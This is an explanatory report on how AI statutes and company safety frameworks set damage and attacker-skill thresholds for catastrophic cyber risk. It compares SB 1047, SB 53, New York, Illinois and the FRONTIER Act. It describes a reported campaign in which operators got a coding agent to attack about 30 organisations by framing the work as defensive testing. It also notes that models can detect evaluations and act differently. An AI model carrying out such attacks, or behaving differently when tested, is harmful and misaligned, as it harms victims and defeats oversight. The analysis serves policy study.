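# Damage thresholds and attacker-skill thresholds for catastrophic cyber risk in AI law

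## What a catastrophic cyber threshold is and what it triggers

A catastrophic cyber threshold is a line, set in advance, beyond which lawmakers or an AI developer treat the risk of a cyberattack as extreme. A developer whose model crosses the line may have to run more tests, add safeguards, withhold the model, notify the state or pay a penalty.

Catastrophic cyber thresholds are usually defined either by the amount of harm or by how much a model increases what an attacker can do. Statutes and bills in the United States mostly use harm, measured in deaths and dollars. California Senate Bill 53 (2025), or SB 53, which applies to developers of the most advanced models, sets its threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion of property damage, in a single incident. Most AI companies use the increase in attacker capability in their published safety policies.

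Damage thresholds and attacker-skill thresholds can lead to opposite conclusions about the same model. Suppose a moderately skilled criminal, who can run other people's break-in tools but cannot write new ones, asks a newly released model to help attack a regional power company. The model finds a flaw in the company's remote-access software, writes code to exploit it and guides the criminal from the office network to the machines that control the substations. Staff notice within hours and disconnect those machines. The repairs cost $6 million and nobody loses power.

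A damage threshold depends on how much harm the model caused or could foreseeably cause. The incident's $6 million in damage is far below the statutory figures, so it doesn't meet the threshold. Applying the threshold before release would have required forecasting how many criminals would try this, how often they would reach the control systems and how long the power outages would last. An attacker-skill threshold depends on whether the model let a moderately skilled criminal do what only a more expert team could do before. Here it did, regardless of how quickly the company's staff reacted.

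An attack can meet a damage threshold without meeting an attacker-skill threshold. Suppose a state intelligence service uses an AI model to tidy up code for an attack it could have mounted anyway, and the attack blacks out a region for weeks in winter. The damage may exceed every statutory figure even though the model added little. SB 53 partly addresses this problem by counting only harm to which the developer's model materially contributes.

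### The kinds of threshold

A **compute threshold** is based on the amount of calculation used to train a model, measured in floating-point operations. SB 53 sets the threshold at 10^26 operations. The main advantage of this measure is that developers can estimate it before training starts. But *Legal Considerations for Defining "Frontier Model"* points out that compute is a proxy for capability, which is itself a proxy for risk. *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* (2025) adds that nearly every major AI regulation assumes larger training runs are the main source of new capability, an assumption that events had undermined by early 2025.

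A **capability threshold** is a level of model ability at which a developer must add safeguards or hold the model back. This was the most common type of threshold in company policies when the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose members include Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, published its brief *Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025). According to the brief, this is because ability is easier to measure than risk and more closely linked to the danger than compute is.

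An **attacker-skill threshold** is a capability threshold defined by the help a model gives to an attacker with a specified level of skill or resources. Executive Order 14110, President Biden's 2023 order on AI, which President Trump rescinded in January 2025, specified the attacker's skill level for biological and similar weapons but not for cyber operations. Its weapons clause described models that substantially lower the barrier for "non-experts", while its cyber clause described models that enable powerful offensive operations against a wide range of targets.

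A **damage threshold** is a legal line set by the size of a harm, such as the deaths and dollars in SB 53.

A **risk threshold** pairs a size of harm with a probability. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) offers a template in which the likelihood of cybercriminals using a system to cause X amount of economic damage must not rise by more than Y percentage points. American aviation already uses a risk threshold, under which the probability of a failure that would prevent safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour.

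SB 53 comes close to setting a risk threshold. It gives exact figures for the harm but describes the likelihood only as "foreseeable and material". Two assessors could agree that a model creates a 1-in-500 chance of a billion-dollar attack and still disagree about whether that risk is material.

A risk threshold can help set a capability threshold. Koessler and colleagues recommend that companies first decide how much risk is tolerable, then map how a model's abilities could lead to harm, and set the capability threshold at the level of ability where the risk would exceed that limit. They advise against basing a release decision on a risk estimate alone, because the estimates were still too unreliable when they wrote.

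### Uplift, attackers and targets

**Uplift** is the increase in what an attacker can achieve with a model, compared with the same attacker without it. Suppose that middling criminals succeed in 2 of every 100 attempts on power companies without the invented model and in 12 of every 100 with it. The uplift is 10 percentage points. Getting from there to damage takes two more numbers:

extra expected damage = number of attempts × uplift × average damage per success

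With 50 attempts a year and $6 million in damage per success, the model adds an average of 50 × 0.10 × $6 million, or $30 million, in damage a year. Testers can try to measure the uplift of 0.10 in a laboratory, but not the number of attempts or the damage per success, which depend on how many criminals are interested and how well power companies defend themselves. An average also does not show the rare break-in that becomes a long blackout, which is the event a catastrophe threshold is meant to cover.

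"Without the model" also needs a definition, because the attacker in the comparison might have only a search engine or might have every rival AI model already on the market. The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) records that Anthropic made its initial assessments against a fixed 2023 baseline, while Meta looked for outcomes that attackers could not reach with existing tools, including other companies' frontier models. The choice of baseline can decide whether a model crosses the threshold. If a rival's model already lets the criminal succeed 11 times in 100, counting that model in the baseline cuts the new model's uplift from ten points to one. The Forum calls the resulting danger "risk creep", in which each model adds a little risk to the last and the total keeps growing, though no single model crosses the line.

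An early version of California's SB 1047 defined a "hazardous capability" as one that enabled listed harms that would be significantly more difficult to cause without the model, according to the California Senate Judiciary Committee. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill in 2024.

An **attacker tier** is a class of attackers grouped by skill and resources, from novices through criminal groups to leading state services. A tool's uplift depends on the tier, because a tool that greatly improves a novice's chances may not help an expert. The borders between tiers are imprecise. One version of California's SB 1047 described an "advanced persistent threat", the top tier, as an adversary with sophisticated expertise and significant resources that can attack by several routes, including physical ones and deception, but it takes judgment to decide how much expertise counts as sophisticated.

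**Critical infrastructure** means the physical or digital systems whose failure would gravely harm security, the economy, or public health and safety. Electricity, water and hospitals are standard examples. The cyber clause of SB 1047 applied only to attacks on such targets, as ASIS International's *California's Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures* describes. A regional power company clearly qualifies, but the firm that sells it billing software may not, even though one attack on a software supplier can reach hundreds of its customers.

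### Four legal jobs

A threshold in a statute can do any of four jobs. SB 53 has a separate line for each of them.

| Job | The line in SB 53 | When someone needs the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Decide who must comply | More than 10^26 training operations, plus annual revenue above $500 million for the heavier duties | Before training, if possible |
| Trigger duties before release | Thresholds that a large developer defines for itself, to identify capabilities that could pose a catastrophic risk | Before release |
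| Trigger an incident report | A "critical safety incident", which in three of its four forms requires actual harm | Soon after the event |
| Ground penalties | Failure to publish, to report, to be truthful or to follow the company's own framework | After the breach |

Most of the duties before release are to disclose information. A large developer must summarise its assessments of catastrophic risk when it deploys a new model. SB 1047 would have gone further by barring developers from releasing a model if they found an unreasonable risk of critical harm, according to the legal blog Inside Global Tech.

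SB 53 penalizes developers for violating its duties, by up to $1 million per violation, whether or not any damage results. A developer that ignored its own published framework could owe a penalty even if no one was harmed. If a model helped cause a billion-dollar blackout but its developer had complied with the act, the act would impose no penalty for the blackout, though other laws might.

A threshold that suits one purpose may fail at another, mainly because of timing. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which a working group prepared at Newsom's request, groups quantities by when they can first be determined. A developer can estimate compute before training, but test results exist only after development, and downstream impact only after deployment. A damage threshold is therefore a poor way to decide who must comply. A company that learns it is covered only after its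 model has hurt someone cannot be expected to have followed rules about its training data.

Compute is unsuitable for the second purpose for a different reason. The invented model would have the same operation count whether or not it could find a way into a power company's systems, so a developer cannot use the count to decide which safeguards the model needs.

Incident reports are the hardest to fit to either threshold. An attacker-skill threshold describes a model, but the state needs to hear about events. If the developer already knew before release that its model gave a moderately skilled criminal ten points of uplift, the break-in doesn't change that measurement, yet officials would want to know about it. A damage threshold does cover events, but only those that caused enough harm. The contained attack on the power company would fall below it, and the state would miss the kind of warning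 that leads reporting systems in other fields to collect near misses. However, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* advises starting with a narrow set of reportable harms, because some systems elsewhere have taken in so many reports that the important ones were lost.

A damage threshold works well for liability because the harm has already happened and a court can measure it, so the remaining dispute is about cause. Koessler and colleagues borrow the legal "but-for" test, under which a model counts as a cause if the harm would not have occurred without it. They add that this test alone would include a very large number of marginal contributions, so the rule must also specify which effects count. A capability threshold is a weak basis for compensation because a high score on a hacking test does not itself injure anyone.

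California's SB 53 contains two definitions of "critical safety incident", evidently because legislators saw that different purposes need different thresholds. The developer's duty to report covers theft of a model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) only if the theft leads to death or bodily injury. The definition in the whistleblower chapter, which helps determine which employees are protected, also includes theft that leads to property damage.

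By January 1, 2027, and every year after that, the California Department of Technology must recommend whether to change the law's definitions of who is covered. It has to aim for definitions that people can apply early and simply, and that outsiders can verify. The department took public comments for this review until June 1, 2026. The mandatory review does not cover the definitions of catastrophic risk or critical safety incident. This omission is strange, because early application, simplicity and outside verification matter at least as much for definitions of what is dangerous.

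### Two tests of a good threshold

The two most important questions about any catastrophic cyber threshold are whether anyone can check it before a model is released and whether it matches the harm that cyberattacks do. LawAI, a legal research institute, combines them when it describes the goal of a threshold as a clear, measurable and verifiable bar that correlates with the risk or benefit at issue.

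A threshold is *testable* if independent assessors, given the same model and the same written threshold, reach the same conclusion before release. Sixteen AI companies accepted a looser standard at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (Raman, Madkour and colleagues, 2025) quotes their commitments: "It should be possible to assess whether thresholds have been breached." This leaves open the important question of who does the assessing. The California working group cites a New York AI rule that let companies determine for themselves whether they were in scope, and widespread "null compliance" followed.

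Agreement between assessors is necessary but not sufficient, because they can all be wrong if the model detects the test and behaves differently in it. Gasser et al. (2026) warn in *AI's Measurement Trap* that models can detect the purpose of an evaluation, and that measures become less reliable once developers optimise for them.

A threshold *tracks harm* if it misses few serious harms and catches few harmless models. Reducing one error tends to increase the other. A line that caught every model able to find flaws in software would have caught the invented one, but also every good programming assistant, because repairing software requires the same ability. The May 2024 text of SB 1047 guarded against misses by covering a model that passed the compute line *or* could be expected to perform as well as one that did. After amendments, the final text guarded against false alarms by covering an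 original model only if it passed the compute line *and* cost more than $100 million to train.

Balancing the errors is partly a value judgment, because misses harm the victims of attacks, while false alarms burden developers and users. Koessler and colleagues suggest a wider margin of safety where the harm is larger and harder to reverse. Somebody also has to decide what counts as serious. A thousand break-ins like the one at the power company would cost $6 billion in total, but none would count under a threshold of $1 billion per incident.

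## How the statutes define catastrophe by deaths and dollars

A statutory definition of catastrophe has six elements, all of which a case must satisfy: the amount of harm, the kinds of loss that count toward it, the causal link to the model, the conduct involved, the boundary of a single event, and the exclusions. After a large cyberattack, lawyers would more likely argue about whether a human supervised the model, or whether lost sales are "property", than about the amount, which attracts the most attention because it is a number. California legislators rewrote every element between March 2024 and September 2025. New York, Illinois and the sponsors of a federal bill then adopted most of the revised definition.

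### The "hazardous capability" test in the first SB 1047

SB 1047 originally combined a damage threshold with a test of uplift. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 1047* (2024), an analysis of the March 2024 text, a model had a "hazardous capability" if it could enable any of four listed harms and that harm would be "significantly more difficult" to cause without a covered model. The listed cyber harm was at least $500 million in damage through attacks on critical infrastructure.

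This definition of hazardous capability required both that the damage be large enough and that it be harder to cause without the model. If a state intelligence service used a model to tidy up its code but could have done $500 million of damage without it, that use would not have given the model a hazardous capability. A model that made it ten times easier to deface small businesses' websites would have met the difficulty test but not the damage threshold.

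The comparison was incomplete because it did not specify an attacker. Without the model, shutting down a power company may be far harder for a novice but no harder for a state attacker. A developer and a regulator could therefore reach opposite answers by each choosing the attacker that suited them, and the word "significantly" set no numerical threshold.

The baseline was clearer because it was an attacker with no covered model at all, so a developer could not argue that a rival's frontier model already offered the same help. This would have prevented the "risk creep" that the Frontier Model Forum describes, but it would also have covered some models that added nothing to what criminals already had.

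Under the March text, abilities that would appear only after outside experts fine-tuned the model (trained it further on new data) also counted. Before training a model, a developer had to decide whether it could reasonably exclude the possibility that the model would have a hazardous capability or come close to one, and certify the answer under penalty of perjury. If it could not, it had to put safeguards in place before training began.

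Only dollar damage counted under the cyber clause, so an attack on a hospital network that killed 200 patients and cost $40 million could have qualified only under a catch-all for "other comparably severe threats".

By June 2024 Senator Scott Wiener had dropped the hazardous capability test from his bill. The version in the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 1047* (2024) used "critical harm" instead, added mass casualties to the cyber clause, and counted damage from a single incident or from several related ones. It also removed the comparison that had accompanied the list of harms. A hazardous capability is a property of a model that someone can at least try to measure in a laboratory, whereas a critical harm is an event. After June the model's ability mattered only because developers had to assess whether it was "reasonably capable" of causing such an event.

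### "Critical harm" in the final SB 1047

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 1047* (2024), as sent to Governor Newsom, set out two ways a cyberattack could count as a critical harm. Both required mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, and that a covered model had "caused or materially enabled" the harm.

The first route covered attacks on critical infrastructure that the model either conducted or gave "precise instructions" for, whether or not a human was in charge. If the criminal in the power company example had done $600 million of damage instead of $6 million, the case would easily have qualified, because the model guided the criminal from the office network to the substations.

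Careful assessors could have disagreed about whether the bill covered other kinds of help. If a model explains only in general terms why industrial control systems tend to accept any command they receive, and the attacker has to work out the rest, that is probably not a precise instruction. A model might also write an email that tricks an engineer into giving up a password. Break-ins often start this way, but the email is not an instruction for conducting an attack. Strictly, neither is finished malicious software. A court might have decided that a model that writes the software is "conducting" part of the attack, or might have applied the bill's catch-all for harms of comparable severity.

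The second route did not restrict targets. It covered a model that acted with "limited human oversight, intervention, or supervision" and did something that would be a crime if a human did it with intent, recklessness or gross negligence. A largely automated attack on a supermarket chain could have qualified.

The bill defined "fine-tuning" and "computing cluster" but not "mass casualties", and it did not say how many casualties were required. A developer could not have known whether the threshold was 10 people or 1,000. In ordinary use, "casualties" includes the injured as well as the dead.

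From January 1, 2026, the state would have adjusted the dollar figure for inflation every year, using the California consumer price index and rounding to the nearest $100. That rounding is very fine given that two competent analysts might differ by hundreds of millions of dollars when estimating the damage.

The definition also counted infrastructure as critical only if its loss would do serious harm "in the state". An attack that blacked out Houston would not have qualified under the first route unless it also did serious harm in California.

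### SB 53 from draft to law

After the veto, Wiener returned in 2025 with SB 53, a bill focused on disclosure. The July 2025 draft, as the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025) describes it, set a numerical casualty threshold for the first time. It defined catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a developer's model would materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 100 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to "rights in money or property". The harm had to arise from "a single incident, scheme, or course of conduct" involving a dangerous capability, one of which was the ability to "conduct or assist in a cyberattack".

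The July draft was broad. It did not specify a type of target, it covered help to human attackers as well as attacks by the model itself, and it allowed the damage from a long campaign to be counted together.

Newsom signed a narrower text on September 29, 2025, and it took effect on January 1, 2026, as Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) records. The enacted wording, available in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, lowers the casualty figure to more than 50 people and keeps the $1 billion. The harm must now arise from "a single incident", with no mention of schemes or courses of conduct. The loss must be "damage to, or loss of, property". And the model must be doing one of three things:

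- providing expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon;
- carrying out a cyberattack, or what would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a human did it, with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision";
- evading the control of its developer or user.

Deaths and serious injuries count together, so 20 deaths and 31 serious injuries are enough. Casualties and property damage are not combined, so an attack that seriously injures 45 people and destroys $900 million of property meets neither threshold, even though most people would consider it worse than one that destroys $1.1 billion of property and hurts nobody. The act does not define "serious injury" or "cyberattack".

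The enacted law is wider than SB 1047 in one important way, because it does not mention critical infrastructure. An attack on a bank, a retailer or the firm that sells billing software to power companies can therefore count. Harm from an unreleased model can also count, because the causal clause covers a developer's "development, storage, use, or deployment", which includes accidents during internal use and harm done with a stolen copy.

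SB 53's damage threshold of $1 billion is twice SB 1047's. One might expect it to be lower, because SB 53 mostly requires developers to publish and report, whereas SB 1047 could have kept a model off the market, which would have made a false alarm expensive. The $1 billion is also not adjusted for inflation. If prices rise by 3% a year, $1 billion in ten years will be worth about $744 million in today's money, so the law will gradually cover smaller attacks without being amended.

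### The human-oversight clause

SB 53's cyber clause covers only attacks carried out with "no meaningful human oversight, intervention, or supervision." This condition affects which cyberattacks count more than any figure in the statute does. People seeking money, secrets or disruption direct most harmful hacking. If their direction counts as meaningful oversight, the clause does not cover those attacks, however much damage they do.

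A campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025 is a good test of these definitions. Anthropic reported that a group it attributed to the Chinese state had used Claude Code, its coding agent, against about 30 organizations, including technology companies, financial institutions and government agencies, and had broken into a small number of them. The model did an estimated 80–90% of the tactical work, which included scanning networks, finding and exploiting flaws, collecting passwords and sorting the stolen data. Human operators chose the targets and stepped in at perhaps four to six points in each campaign, such as to approve the move from scanning to exploitation or decide which data to take. They got the model to carry out the attacks by presenting them as defensive testing for a security firm.

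The campaign would not have met SB 53's definition in any case, because there were no reported deaths and nothing close to $1 billion in losses. If the operators had ordered the model to wipe the victims' systems at the end, and the damage had come to $2 billion, whether the campaign met the definition would depend on what "oversight" means.

Whether anyone supervised the model could depend on its share of the work or on who made the important decisions. If a model does nine-tenths of an attack faster than any person could follow, there is a decent argument that nobody is meaningfully supervising it. But the operators picked the victims and approved each escalation, much as a building contractor supervises a site without laying bricks. The reading based on decisions seems closer to the words of the statute, which concern oversight and not labor, and it would leave the $2 billion attack outside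 the definition.

The drafting history supports the same reading. The second route in SB 1047 applied when human oversight was "limited", and four to six decisions in a long campaign look limited. The July draft of SB 53 had no oversight condition for cyberattacks. In a second analysis, for a hearing on September 11, 2025, the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection listed changes that had narrowed the bill "to address opposition concerns". One of them folded "dangerous capabilities" into the definition of catastrophic risk and dropped the word "assist". A court that noticed the deletion would hesitate to read the word back into the statute.

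There is some evidence for a wider reading. In the act's findings, the legislature expresses concern about catastrophic risks from "both malicious uses and malfunctions", and gives AI-enabled hacking as an example. It would be odd for legislators to then leave out nearly every hack directed by a malicious human. One could also argue that "human oversight" means oversight by somebody responsible, such as the developer, and not by the criminal. But the statute uses only the word "human" here, while its clause on loss of control names the "developer or user".

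That loss-of-control clause is unlikely to fill the gap, because Claude was following its users' instructions when it attacked the 30 organizations. The operators got around Anthropic's controls by lying to the model, which is different from the model evading control.

For biological weapons, unlike cyberattacks, SB 53 counts expert-level help to a human and doesn't require the model to act alone. A model that guides a terrorist through making a pathogen can therefore pose a catastrophic risk under the act, but one that guides a criminal through shutting down a water system probably can't, unless the criminal lets it carry out the attack on its own.

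This also causes problems before release, because whether an attack counts depends partly on how closely the attacker chooses to watch the model, which a developer cannot test. The same model would pose a catastrophic risk if careless criminals used it, but not if attentive ones did. On the narrower reading, a developer could also publish a frontier AI framework that ignored human-directed hacking and still cover every cyber risk that the statute defines as catastrophic.

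### Which losses count, and what is one incident

SB 53 defines property as "tangible or intangible property", so wrecked transformers plainly count. Erased data probably counts too, since data can be intangible property, and so does stolen money. A fall in the victim's share price does not count, because the September amendments excluded lost equity value.

Lost business is hard to classify, and it may be the most expensive consequence of a long outage. Suppose a fully automated attack destroys $300 million of equipment at a power company, and the blackout costs shops and factories in the region $1.4 billion in sales. Under SB 1047, which referred simply to "damage", a regulator could have argued that the whole $1.7 billion counted. Under SB 53, the $300 million counts, but the rest counts only if lost sales are a "loss of property". If they aren't, the total falls $700 million short of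 the threshold. The July draft's "rights in money or property" might have covered somewhat more, such as payments already due under contracts, but that phrase was also unclear.

Espionage is hard to classify as property damage because the owner still has a design after spies copy it. A trade secret can lose most of its value once a competitor knows it, which looks like damage to intangible property, but people can disagree about what the secret was worth, and the value may take years to disappear.

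"Single incident" is just as uncertain, because the act does not define "incident". If a model finds a flaw in billing software that 400 utilities use, and over three weeks it breaks into all of them without supervision, doing $3 million of damage each time, the total damage is $1.2 billion. That passes the threshold if the campaign is one incident, but if each break-in is a separate incident, each reaches only 0.3% of the threshold. SB 1047 covered a "series of cyberattacks", and the July draft of SB 53 covered a "scheme", so either would have added up the damage. Because legislators removed that language from SB 53, a developer's lawyer would have a reasonable argument that these are 400 incidents. A regulator could answer that one flaw and one operation make one incident.

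### What is left of the uplift test

SB 53's exclusions include a weaker form of the comparison from March 2024. The law does not count risk from information that is "publicly accessible in a substantially similar form" from a source other than a foundation model. For example, if a criminal could have found the same attack plan on a website, the risk from a model providing it does not count as a catastrophic risk.

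SB 1047's final version of this exclusion covered information that an "ordinary person" could reasonably get from sources other than a covered model. If the parts of a plan were scattered across 40 technical papers, an ordinary person could not assemble them, so SB 1047 would have counted the plan. SB 53 may well count it too, because its test concerns the form of the information, and 40 papers are arguably not "substantially similar" to one finished plan. The tests could differ if a specialist had posted the finished plan in an obscure corner of the internet, where SB 53's exclusion would apply but SB 1047's might not have.

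SB 1047 and SB 53 also use different baselines. A small, free AI model that fell below SB 1047's compute and cost thresholds was not a "covered model", so developers could have pointed to it as a public source. SB 53 excludes all foundation models from the comparison, whatever their size, which again guards against risk creep.

Neither exclusion replaces the original test. Both concern information, but much of the danger from a capable agent comes from the work it does, such as trying thousands of passwords or adjusting an exploit until it runs. For that work, the remaining comparison is SB 53's causal requirement that the model "materially contribute" to the harm. The law also excludes harm from a model combined with other software if the model's contribution was not material. The campaign that Anthropic disclosed relied mostly on ordinary open-source hacking tools, but the model operated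 them, so its contribution would surely have been material.

### New York and Illinois

New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education Act (RAISE Act) started with different figures. The version Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025 concerned "critical harms", which Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025) describes as the death or serious injury of 100 or more people or at least $1 billion of damage.

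Those figures never took effect. The amending bill, the New York State Senate's *S. 8828*, repealed the article and substituted California's definition almost word for word, including the 50 people, the single incident and the oversight clause. Like California's, the new definition counts intangible property and leaves out lost equity value. Hochul signed the bill on March 27, 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments*. The bill adds that developers keep the right to argue that another person, entity or factor was responsible for the harm. Any developer would argue this after an attack by a foreign intelligence service.

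Illinois followed with SB 315. The version in the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* has the same figures, three kinds of conduct and definition of property. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) calls the enacted definition "virtually identical" to California's and New York's. CBS News' *Pritzker signs new Illinois law creating accountability for artificial intelligence developers* reports that Governor JB Pritzker signed the bill in July 2026 after both chambers passed it almost unanimously. The Illinois law and the amended RAISE Act both take effect on January 1, 2027.

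Uniform wording lets developers write one assessment for three states, but it also gives the three laws the same gaps. If a court in one state decides that an attack falls outside the definition because a criminal supervised it, developers will cite that decision in the other two.

### The federal bills

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released the Great American AI Act as a discussion draft on June 4, 2026 (Obernolte, *Obernolte, Trahan release a discussion draft of the Great American AI Act*, 2026). The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* found that the draft's definition of catastrophic risk largely aligns with the state laws.

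In July the sponsors put the draft's rules for frontier developers into a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (Baeza Garcia, 2026, *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*). The bill is H.R. 9925 and has five original cosponsors, according to Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026). It is not law. As of September 17, House committees had approved 11 AI bills over the summer, and none had reached the floor (Saxena, 2026, *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer*).

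The *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House of Representatives bill, keeps the thresholds of 50 people and $1 billion and the single-incident requirement. Like California's law, it counts intangible property and excludes lost equity value. The important change is to the weapons clause, which in the state laws covers expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon. The bill adds a "cyber weapon" to the list and replaces "expert-level assistance" with "assistance that is not publicly available".

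The weapons clause has no oversight condition, so the federal definition covers much of the human-directed misuse that California dropped. In the power company example, the model found an unknown flaw and wrote code to exploit it. If that code counts as a cyber weapon and the damage had passed $1 billion, the case would have fit the federal definition even though a criminal directed every step.

But the bill does not define "cyber weapon". Code that destroys a generator's controls probably is one, but a stolen password probably isn't, even though an attacker who logs in with it and misuses the company's own administrative tools may do just as much damage. In the campaign that Anthropic disclosed, the operators mostly used open-source tools that security professionals also use, so the developer could argue that its model neither developed nor released a weapon.

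"Not publicly available" is an attempt to measure uplift without specifying an attacker, which avoids having to define expertise. It also makes a model's risk depend on what else is on the market. The bill's exclusion for public information, like SB 53's, does not count other foundation models as public sources, but the weapons clause lacks that wording. A developer could therefore argue that help is "publicly available" once a rival's free model offers it, or even that its own model makes the help public by being open to everyone. Congress presumably does not intend that, and adding similar wording to the weapons clause would prevent it.

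| Element | SB 1047, final text | SB 53, July 2025 draft | SB 53 as enacted | FRONTIER Act bill |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amount | "Mass casualties" or at least $500 million | More than 100 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion | More than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion | Same as SB 53 as enacted |
| Kind of loss | "Damage" | Damage to "rights in money or property" | Damage to or loss of tangible or intangible property, but not equity value | Same as SB 53 as enacted |
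| Causal link | Model caused or materially enabled the harm | Developer's activity materially contributes | Developer's activity materially contributes | Developer's activity materially contributes |
| Cyber conduct | Attack on critical infrastructure, or precise instructions for one; any crime with limited human oversight | Conducting or assisting in a cyberattack | Cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight | Cyberattack with no meaningful human oversight; non-public help with a "cyber weapon" |
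| One event | One cyberattack or a series | Single incident, scheme or course of conduct | Single incident | Single incident |
| Public information | Does not count if an ordinary person could get it elsewhere | No exclusion | Does not count if available elsewhere in similar form | Same as SB 53 as enacted |
| Status | Newsom vetoed it in 2024 | Legislators replaced it in September 2025 | In force since January 1, 2026; New York and Illinois follow in 2027 | Pending in the House |

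### How likely is "foreseeable and material"?

New York and Illinois copied SB 53's "foreseeable and material risk", and none of the three laws specifies a probability or the period over which to measure the risk. Suppose a developer estimates a 0.2% chance each year that its model will cause a billion-dollar attack, or about 1% over five years on the market. If the developer measures the risk per year and a regulator measures it over the model's whole time on the market, they could accept the same estimate and still disagree about whether the risk is material.

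Developers have little to fear from taking a lenient view of which risks are material. SB 53 prohibits materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, but it exempts statements that are made in good faith and are reasonable in the circumstances. Because the law doesn't specify how probable a risk must be to count as material, it would be difficult to show that a developer was unreasonable to call a 1% risk immaterial.

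The FRONTIER Act goes a little further, because it would require assessors to consider likelihood. Under its standard for adequate mitigation, a model's anticipated benefits must outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking account of the "probability and magnitude" of both. However, the bill sets no limit on how likely a catastrophe can be, and because it weighs risk against benefits, a very useful model could carry a risk that would be unacceptable in a less useful one.

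### Where the figures came from

The figures have little public explanation. SB 1047's opening findings warn of weapons "with cyber-offensive capabilities" but don't connect that danger to the $500 million figure. SB 53's findings likewise give no reason for the figures of 50 people or $1 billion.

The drop from 100 people to 50 is especially puzzling. The Assembly committee's September analysis presents the amendments as concessions to the bill's opponents, who included the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress, an industry association. But a lower threshold covers more incidents, which favors the other side, and the change does not appear on the committee's list. The lower casualty figure may have been traded for a narrower range of covered conduct. The committee's synopsis also misstates the threshold as "more than 50 deaths", although serious injuries count too.

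The matching figures in the four texts trace back to one round of amendments in Sacramento in the late summer of 2025. Hochul's amendments brought New York's law closer to California's, and Illinois legislators modeled their bill on both states' laws in the hope of encouraging a national standard. The figures are therefore not four independent judgments about how much harm is catastrophic.

The damage thresholds may also be hard to change. The FRONTIER Act would let an under secretary of commerce raise the compute, revenue and spending thresholds that decide which developers it covers, taking inflation into account. It gives no such power over the 50-person and $1 billion damage thresholds, so Congress would have to amend the law to change either.

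## How company frameworks define danger by the attacker a model helps

AI companies can change their thresholds without new legislation. Anthropic rewrote its safety policy in February 2026, Google DeepMind added a new kind of threshold in April, and OpenAI announced in August that it would revise its own.

The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) collects six companies' cyber thresholds as of January 2026 and reports a consensus on two dangers: models that help people with little expertise carry out sophisticated attacks, and models that carry out whole attacks by themselves. The consensus on the first danger is weaker than the paper suggests, because only Amazon and Microsoft describe the attacker in the text of their thresholds. The other four companies describe a task, a harm or both.

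### The parts of an attacker-skill threshold

A complete attacker-skill threshold specifies the attacker, the help the model gives, the target, and the baseline of tools the attacker already has. In the power company example, the attacker might be a criminal who can run other people's tools but not write new ones, and the target might be a utility with up-to-date software. A model would meet the threshold if it let this criminal get from the office network to the substation controls, when the criminal could not do so with a search engine and last year's models.

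In January 2026, none of the six companies specified all four parts for cyberattacks. Several of their thresholds refer to a "zero-day", a flaw that the software's maker does not know about and so has not fixed.

| Threshold, January 2026 | Attacker | What the model does | Target | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Moderately skilled | Helps to find new, high-value flaws and automate their exploitation | Any | Public research and tools |
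| Microsoft, high | Low- to medium-skilled | Helps to create and conduct highly disruptive or destructive attacks | Any, including critical infrastructure | Not stated |
| Microsoft, critical | Low-skilled, or expert with ample resources | Helps the novice exploit major flaws, or the expert carry out novel strategies | Hardened, for the expert | Not stated |
| OpenAI, high | Not stated | Removes bottlenecks to larger-scale attacks by automating them | "Reasonably hardened", for whole operations | Existing bottlenecks |
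| OpenAI, critical | Not stated | Builds zero-day exploits without human help, or plans and executes novel attacks | Hardened | Not stated |
| Meta, Cyber 1 | Not stated | Automates a complete break-in | Well-protected corporate network | Black-market prices, or time |
| Meta, Cyber 2 | Not stated | Finds and exploits critical zero-days before defenders can fix them | Popular, well-secured software | Black-market prices, or time |
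| Google DeepMind | Not stated | Gives enough help with high-impact attacks to add severe expected harm | Any | Not stated |

Companies usually describe the amount of help with an adjective. Amazon requires "material" uplift and Microsoft "meaningful" uplift, and the Frontier Model Forum concedes that developers have to use their own judgment about what such words mean. This is difficult partly because the same help can look large or small depending on the measure. The earlier rise from 2 successes in 100 attempts to 12 is a gain of only ten percentage points, but also a sixfold increase, and it cuts the average number of attempts per success from 50 to about 8.

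The target matters because a model may be able to break into a badly maintained network but not a well-maintained one. Meta's first threshold assumes a network with every software update installed and multi-factor authentication, which requires a second proof of identity besides a password. A model that could break into every neglected water utility in a state, but not a well-run bank, would not meet this threshold. OpenAI and Microsoft use the word "hardened", which is also open to dispute, since the Forum found little agreement on what counts as good security practice.

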